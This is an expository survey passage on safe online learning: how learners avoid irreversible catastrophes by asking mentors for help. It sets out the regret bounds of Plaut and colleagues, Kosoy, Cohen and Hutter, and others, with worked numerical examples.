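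A baseline constraint works better when prompts change, because the learner checks each new pair against the baseline on the current prompt. Deb and colleagues' guarantee for general reward functions holds even if prompts change in response to the learner's earlier actions, but it assumes that the reward of each answer to a given prompt stays fixed. If a drug is recalled, the baseline's advice to take it becomes dangerous, and the learner may keep falling back on that advice until someone replaces the baseline.

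## Asking for help to avoid irreversible errors

A trusted baseline is of little use in a situation it wasn't designed for, and a learner that tries actions there to find out which are dangerous may make a mistake it can't undo. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A learner has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the learner picks at random, its expected regret over a million rounds is about 500,000. A learner that favors one action does even worse when the other is the good one, so no learner can guarantee success by trial.

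*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow linearly. Most regret bounds for tasks with lasting consequences assume that there are no traps or that the learner is regularly reset. Others compare the learner only with the best it could still do after its earlier choices, so a learner stuck in a trap accumulates no further regret for having entered it. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

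### Why a low average risk is not enough

Sublinear regret is the wrong standard for catastrophes, even if the loss in each round is exactly the probability of a catastrophe in that round. Suppose that from round 2 on, the chance of a catastrophe in round t is 1/√t. Over a million rounds these chances add up to about 2,000, so the average is 0.002 and tends to zero as the run gets longer. But the chance of getting through even the first 100 rounds without a catastrophe is about one in 770 million.

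The chance of survival is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. At a constant risk of one in a million per round, the chance of surviving a million rounds is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. A 99% chance of surviving them would require an average risk of about one in 100 million per round.

The sum of the risks is still a useful upper bound on the chance of at least one catastrophe. This bound is informative only when it is below 1, so the total risk has to be small, not just the average.

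### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build this into the learner's objective. In each round the learner sees an input, such as a patient's record. It then either acts or asks a mentor, such as a doctor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe on input x, given that none has happened yet. Regret over the run is

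(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the learner's payoffs).

Regret here compares the learner with the mentor, who need not be the best possible decision-maker. If the mentor would get through the run safely with probability 99.9% and the learner with probability 99.5%, the regret is 0.004.

The learner's regret must be subconstant, meaning that the total tends to zero as T grows, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help must also tend to zero. Regret is smaller in a longer run because the learner knows T from the start and sets its level of caution accordingly, not because risk it has already taken goes away.

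The learner never observes the payoffs, since in reality people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. Everything it knows comes from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer to more than one case, it relies on an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, mentor's action on x) − μ(x, mentor's action on x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

The right treatment for one patient is almost as safe for a very similar patient. If L is 1 and their records are 0.001 apart, using the other patient's treatment adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

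### When asking for help fails

Even with a mentor and local generalization, no algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions succeeds in every problem. Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove that the worst-case regret of any such algorithm tends to 1, which means the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

In the construction, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the proof divides this range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a small risk that rises from zero at the section's borders to L/2 times the section's width in the middle. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in any other.

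Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. The learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses in about 90% of rounds and is wrong in half of those. Wrong actions have an average risk of 0.000025, so after 450,000 of them the chance of survival is e^(−11.25), or about one in 77,000.

The learner could solve this particular problem by asking once in every section. But the theorem allows the number of sections to depend on how many questions the algorithm asks, so there can always be more sections than questions. There must also be fewer sections than rounds, because narrow sections contain little risk. With a million sections, a learner that guessed in every round would still have an 88% chance of surviving.

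The mentor in these problems follows a policy of unlimited complexity. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that one of two conditions holds:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner, if the learner hears the right answer after every guess and some policy in the class is always right.
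- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the policies can assign every possible combination of two actions.

For example, suppose each policy approves an operation when a test reading is above its own cutoff. This class of policies has a VC dimension of 1. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always choose a reading between the known approvals and the known refusals, then declare the learner's guess wrong. Readings that arrive at random rarely fall into that gap as it shrinks.

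These same conditions make ordinary online learning possible, so Plaut and colleagues conclude that a mentor and local generalization are enough to offset the risk of catastrophe.

### Asking only in unfamiliar cases

Their algorithm combines a standard learner called Hedge with a rule for asking:

1. Make a finite list of policies that approximates the class, and give each policy the same weight.
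2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability. After an answer, reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Find the most similar recorded input on which the mentor took that action. If it is too far from the current input, ask the mentor. If not, take the proposed action.

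Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, where a mistake is any action that differs from the mentor's. Step 4 limits the risk from each mistake, because the learner acts alone only if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar case. The total added risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes times L times the largest distance the learner accepts.

The 2025 paper replaces Hedge with any learner that works well when catastrophes are impossible. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each input, L is 1, and the Littlestone dimension is 10. A learner that heard the mentor's answer in every round would make at most 10 mistakes. This learner makes more, because it can correct a mistake only if it happens to ask in that round. The table leaves out the questions from step 4, which are fewer than the random ones.

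| | 1 million rounds | 10 billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 32,000 | 32 million |
| Share of rounds | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| Expected mistakes, at most | 316 | 3,162 |
| Largest distance the learner accepts | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Added risk of catastrophe over the whole run, at most | 0.32 | 0.032 |

The longer run has ten times as many mistakes, but each adds only a hundredth of the risk, so the total falls.

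### High reward without resets

A learner could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. The product objective also evaluates the mentor and the learner on the same inputs, so it doesn't account for better situations the mentor might have reached. Plaut and colleagues (2025) therefore prove a second result, in which the mentor and the learner start in the same state and their own actions determine the states they reach afterward. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret is 999,999 over a million rounds.

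The same algorithm works here unchanged. Since the learner never sees the payoffs, it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, and its guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses definitions based on the chance of moving into particular sets of states. It shows that the learner's states stay close to the mentor's, as long as advice from a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states.

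Regret then has two parts, the loss from being in worse states and the loss from taking worse actions there. If r is the bound on total added risk, then over T rounds the first part is at most rT and the second at most r. With r = 0.032 and 10 billion rounds, the learner loses at most about 320 million in reward, or 3.2% of the maximum. Roughly, the learner has at most a 3.2% chance of leaving the mentor's path, after which it may earn nothing. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an unlimited number of states without resets.

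### Learners that reason about possible worlds

Earlier work used Bayesian reasoning instead of similarity to decide when to ask. Kosoy's learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how an advisor behaves. It repeatedly draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action under one of them, the learner lets the advisor act instead.

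This check works because Kosoy assumes a "sane" advisor, who never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe. Even if the advisor is otherwise bad at the job, the learner can still come close to the best possible reward, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only the mentor's level of reward.

Ignoring all other factors, if the learner plans about a million rounds ahead, Kosoy's regret bound is on the order of 32,000 and the learner hands over only about 32 decisions. It needs so little help because it only has to choose among a few hypotheses, rather than learn what to do in every region of a large space. With 100 hypotheses, however, both figures rise by a factor of at least 1,000, and the regret bound gives no guarantee until the learner plans more than a trillion rounds ahead.

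Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible worlds. Their learner selects the most probable worlds until their total probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best result in the worst of these worlds. It tends to ask a mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that policy. Over time, the learner does at least as well as the mentor and the chance of asking tends to zero, but Cohen and Hutter cannot say how quickly.

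Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For each such event, the learner considers a world that is identical to the true one until the event occurs and gives zero reward afterwards. No observation can count against this world before the event, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner always takes it into account and avoids the event. The chance that the learner ever causes the event first is at most

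(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world and c is the probability of the alternative world divided by w. For w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, keeping this chance below 1% requires β = 99.99999%. If the mentor acts alone for a while first and w rises to 0.5, a β of 99.995% is enough.

The main attraction of this result is that nobody has to describe the disaster in advance. But it applies equally to a cure for a disease and a plague, since both are new. It also doesn't prevent the mentor from taking the last step toward an event that the learner has brought closer. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin. The learner comes to favor the action with the higher reward, so an observer eventually becomes almost certain that the coin is not fair. This would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

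| Approach | Mentor | What the learner needs from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues (2025) | Any fixed policy, whose risks the learner shares | A class that includes the mentor's policy, and a measure of similarity |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth |
| Cohen and Hutter | A policy on the learner's list, and one that would not cause the disaster | A prior that includes the true world, and possibly unlimited computing power |

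All three assume some form of realizability, so they don't cover a system that is too weak to model its situation but strong enough to do harm.

### Limits on the number of errors

Other theorems count errors instead of measuring their total loss. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and colleagues, 2011) studies a learner that may answer "I don't know" but must never be wrong. *Online Learning with Abstention* treats this as the case where an error carries infinite loss and an abstention carries finite loss. The older mistake-bound model allows a limited number of errors and no abstentions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) shows that the zero-error requirement is strictly harder to meet.

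A learner that must never be wrong may have to ask for help far more often than it would otherwise make mistakes. Suppose that exactly one of a million commands deletes a company's database, and that the learner is told the truth after each answer. If it calls every command safe, it makes at most one mistake, but that mistake is approving the command that deletes the database. To guarantee that it is never wrong, it may have to say "I don't know" 999,999 times.

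Local generalization ensures that a mistake in a familiar situation carries little risk. Plaut and colleagues (2024) show that without it, avoiding catastrophe can require zero mistakes, which is impossible in general even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs. The optimal mistake bound can also be hard to calculate. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can approximate the Littlestone dimension, which determines this bound, to within a constant factor, assuming that certain logic problems are hard.

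*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) proves mistake bounds for a simple model of a language model. A "language" is a set of valid strings. In each round the generator writes a new string, and an adversary then reveals a valid one. The generator gives every candidate language a weight and writes the string for which the languages containing it have the highest total weight. It then drops each language that excludes the revealed string and doubles the weight of each remaining language that excludes the string the generator wrote.

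Every mistake doubles the weight of the true language, while the total weight never increases, so a generator that starts with a million equally weighted candidate languages can make at most 19 mistakes. But those mistakes can come very late. If two candidate languages share a million strings, the generator may write valid strings for a million rounds before its first mistake, so a long run without mistakes does not show that a system has finished learning. For infinitely many languages, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that keeping the number of mistakes low can require the last one to come later.

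Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) aims to prevent all catastrophic errors and has the learner ask its questions before deployment. During training, a judge can label any sequence of observations and actions as catastrophic, including imagined ones. After deployment, the learner cannot ask, and a single catastrophe counts as failure. With unlimited questions, developers could search all possible environments and train the learner on every catastrophe they found, repeating until none remained. But an episode with just 100 yes-or-no observations already has about 10^30 possible sequences, too many to search.

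Christiano therefore suggests training a second model to find situations in which the learner fails, though he doubts that this would work on its own. A powerful system may also take harmful actions that look harmless to people. In that case, he argues, the judge should be a team of people and AI that together are more competent than the system in training.

### Doing nothing when no mentor is available

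*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero, while acting can give a reward of up to 1 or an unlimited loss. The learner knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance from it. If L is 1 and the reward there is 0.5, acting at a distance of 3 loses at most 2.5.

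One algorithm acts only within a trusted region around a familiar situation, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence already shows harm. Its regret is sublinear if inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. When very unusual inputs are common enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from the familiar situation, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret, because it learns nothing by abstaining and risks too much by acting.

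Pausing to ask for help works well for an assistant that can leave a file where it is, but less well for a surgical robot, because stopping halfway through an operation may itself be catastrophic.

### What the assumptions demand

The mentors in these theorems demonstrate an action and do not have to judge the learner's plans. That makes their task easier. Cohen and Hutter warn that a supervisor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. But the learner shares any risk in the mentor's own actions, so even a learner with zero regret may cause a catastrophe.

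Mentors also need time to answer. At one minute per answer, the 32,000 questions in the shorter run above would take about 530 hours. The 32 million questions in the longer run would take about 260 years of full-time work, even though questions are asked in only 0.32% of the rounds.

The learner also needs a reliable measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues (2025) give the example of two X-rays that show spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters, which usually imply nearly the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 millimeters, the measure has to treat the two images as very different. The learner must be able to tell exactly how far an input is from earlier ones, though it does not have to know L or build the measure itself. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem. A single error in the measure is enough to break the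 guarantee. Server commands are a hard case because changing one word can make a command destructive.

The number of dimensions, n, which is how many numbers it takes to describe an input, limits the result most. In the 2025 paper, the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question, the added risk and the average loss of reward all shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms, so they shrink more slowly when n is larger.

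| Dimensions | Value at a million rounds | Rounds needed to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10^44 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 10^404 |

Language models represent each input with thousands of numbers, so the bound would allow the learner to ask for help almost every time. Real inputs may vary in far fewer ways, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting from a set of recorded examples would help considerably.

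Finally, the mentor's policy has to belong to the class the learner knows. If every policy in the class differs from the mentor's in 1% of rounds, the learner may make 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds. With the earlier example's risk of up to 0.001 per mistake, the bound on the added risk rises to 10, which guarantees nothing. Longer runs make this worse, because the number of mistakes grows faster than the risk of each one shrinks.

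### Demonstrations and comparisons

A demonstration, unlike a comparison, shows the learner an action that the mentor considers acceptable in this situation. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a million reward functions are possible and the demonstrations are always correct, a learner needs on the order of 1,400 demonstrations to answer correctly 99% of the time, even when a question has millions of correct answers. The learner does not have to copy the demonstrator's style. But it still gets 1% of answers wrong, and the theorem does not limit how bad those answers are.

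Comparisons between the learner's own proposals do not solve the Heaven or Hell problem, because they show which proposal is better but not whether either is acceptable. If people prefer command A to command B, both may be useful, or both may delete the database and people prefer A because it leaves a clearer log. The assistant cannot tell these cases apart from the comparison alone, so it may cause a catastrophe if it acts and give up all the benefit if it does nothing.

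The problem becomes solvable if one of the two options, such as leaving the files alone, is known to be safe. Raters' choices then show whether a command is worse than doing nothing, and the raters take on much of the mentor's role. This requires raters to understand what the command would do and to judge it before the assistant carries it out.

Small risks are hard to detect from comparisons, even with well-informed raters. A one-in-a-million chance of a loss of 100,000 lowers a command's expected reward by 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a command that is otherwise as good as doing nothing then wins 47.5% of comparisons with doing nothing instead of 50%, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons to notice the difference. A mentor who knows about the risk can avoid the command the first time the assistant asks.

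The guarantees from Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy, and Cohen and Hutter all require the learner to observe what the mentor does, so none of them applies to a learner that receives only pairwise preferences. Deb and colleagues' conservative learner uses only comparisons, but its constraint allows a catastrophe if enough good rounds offset it.
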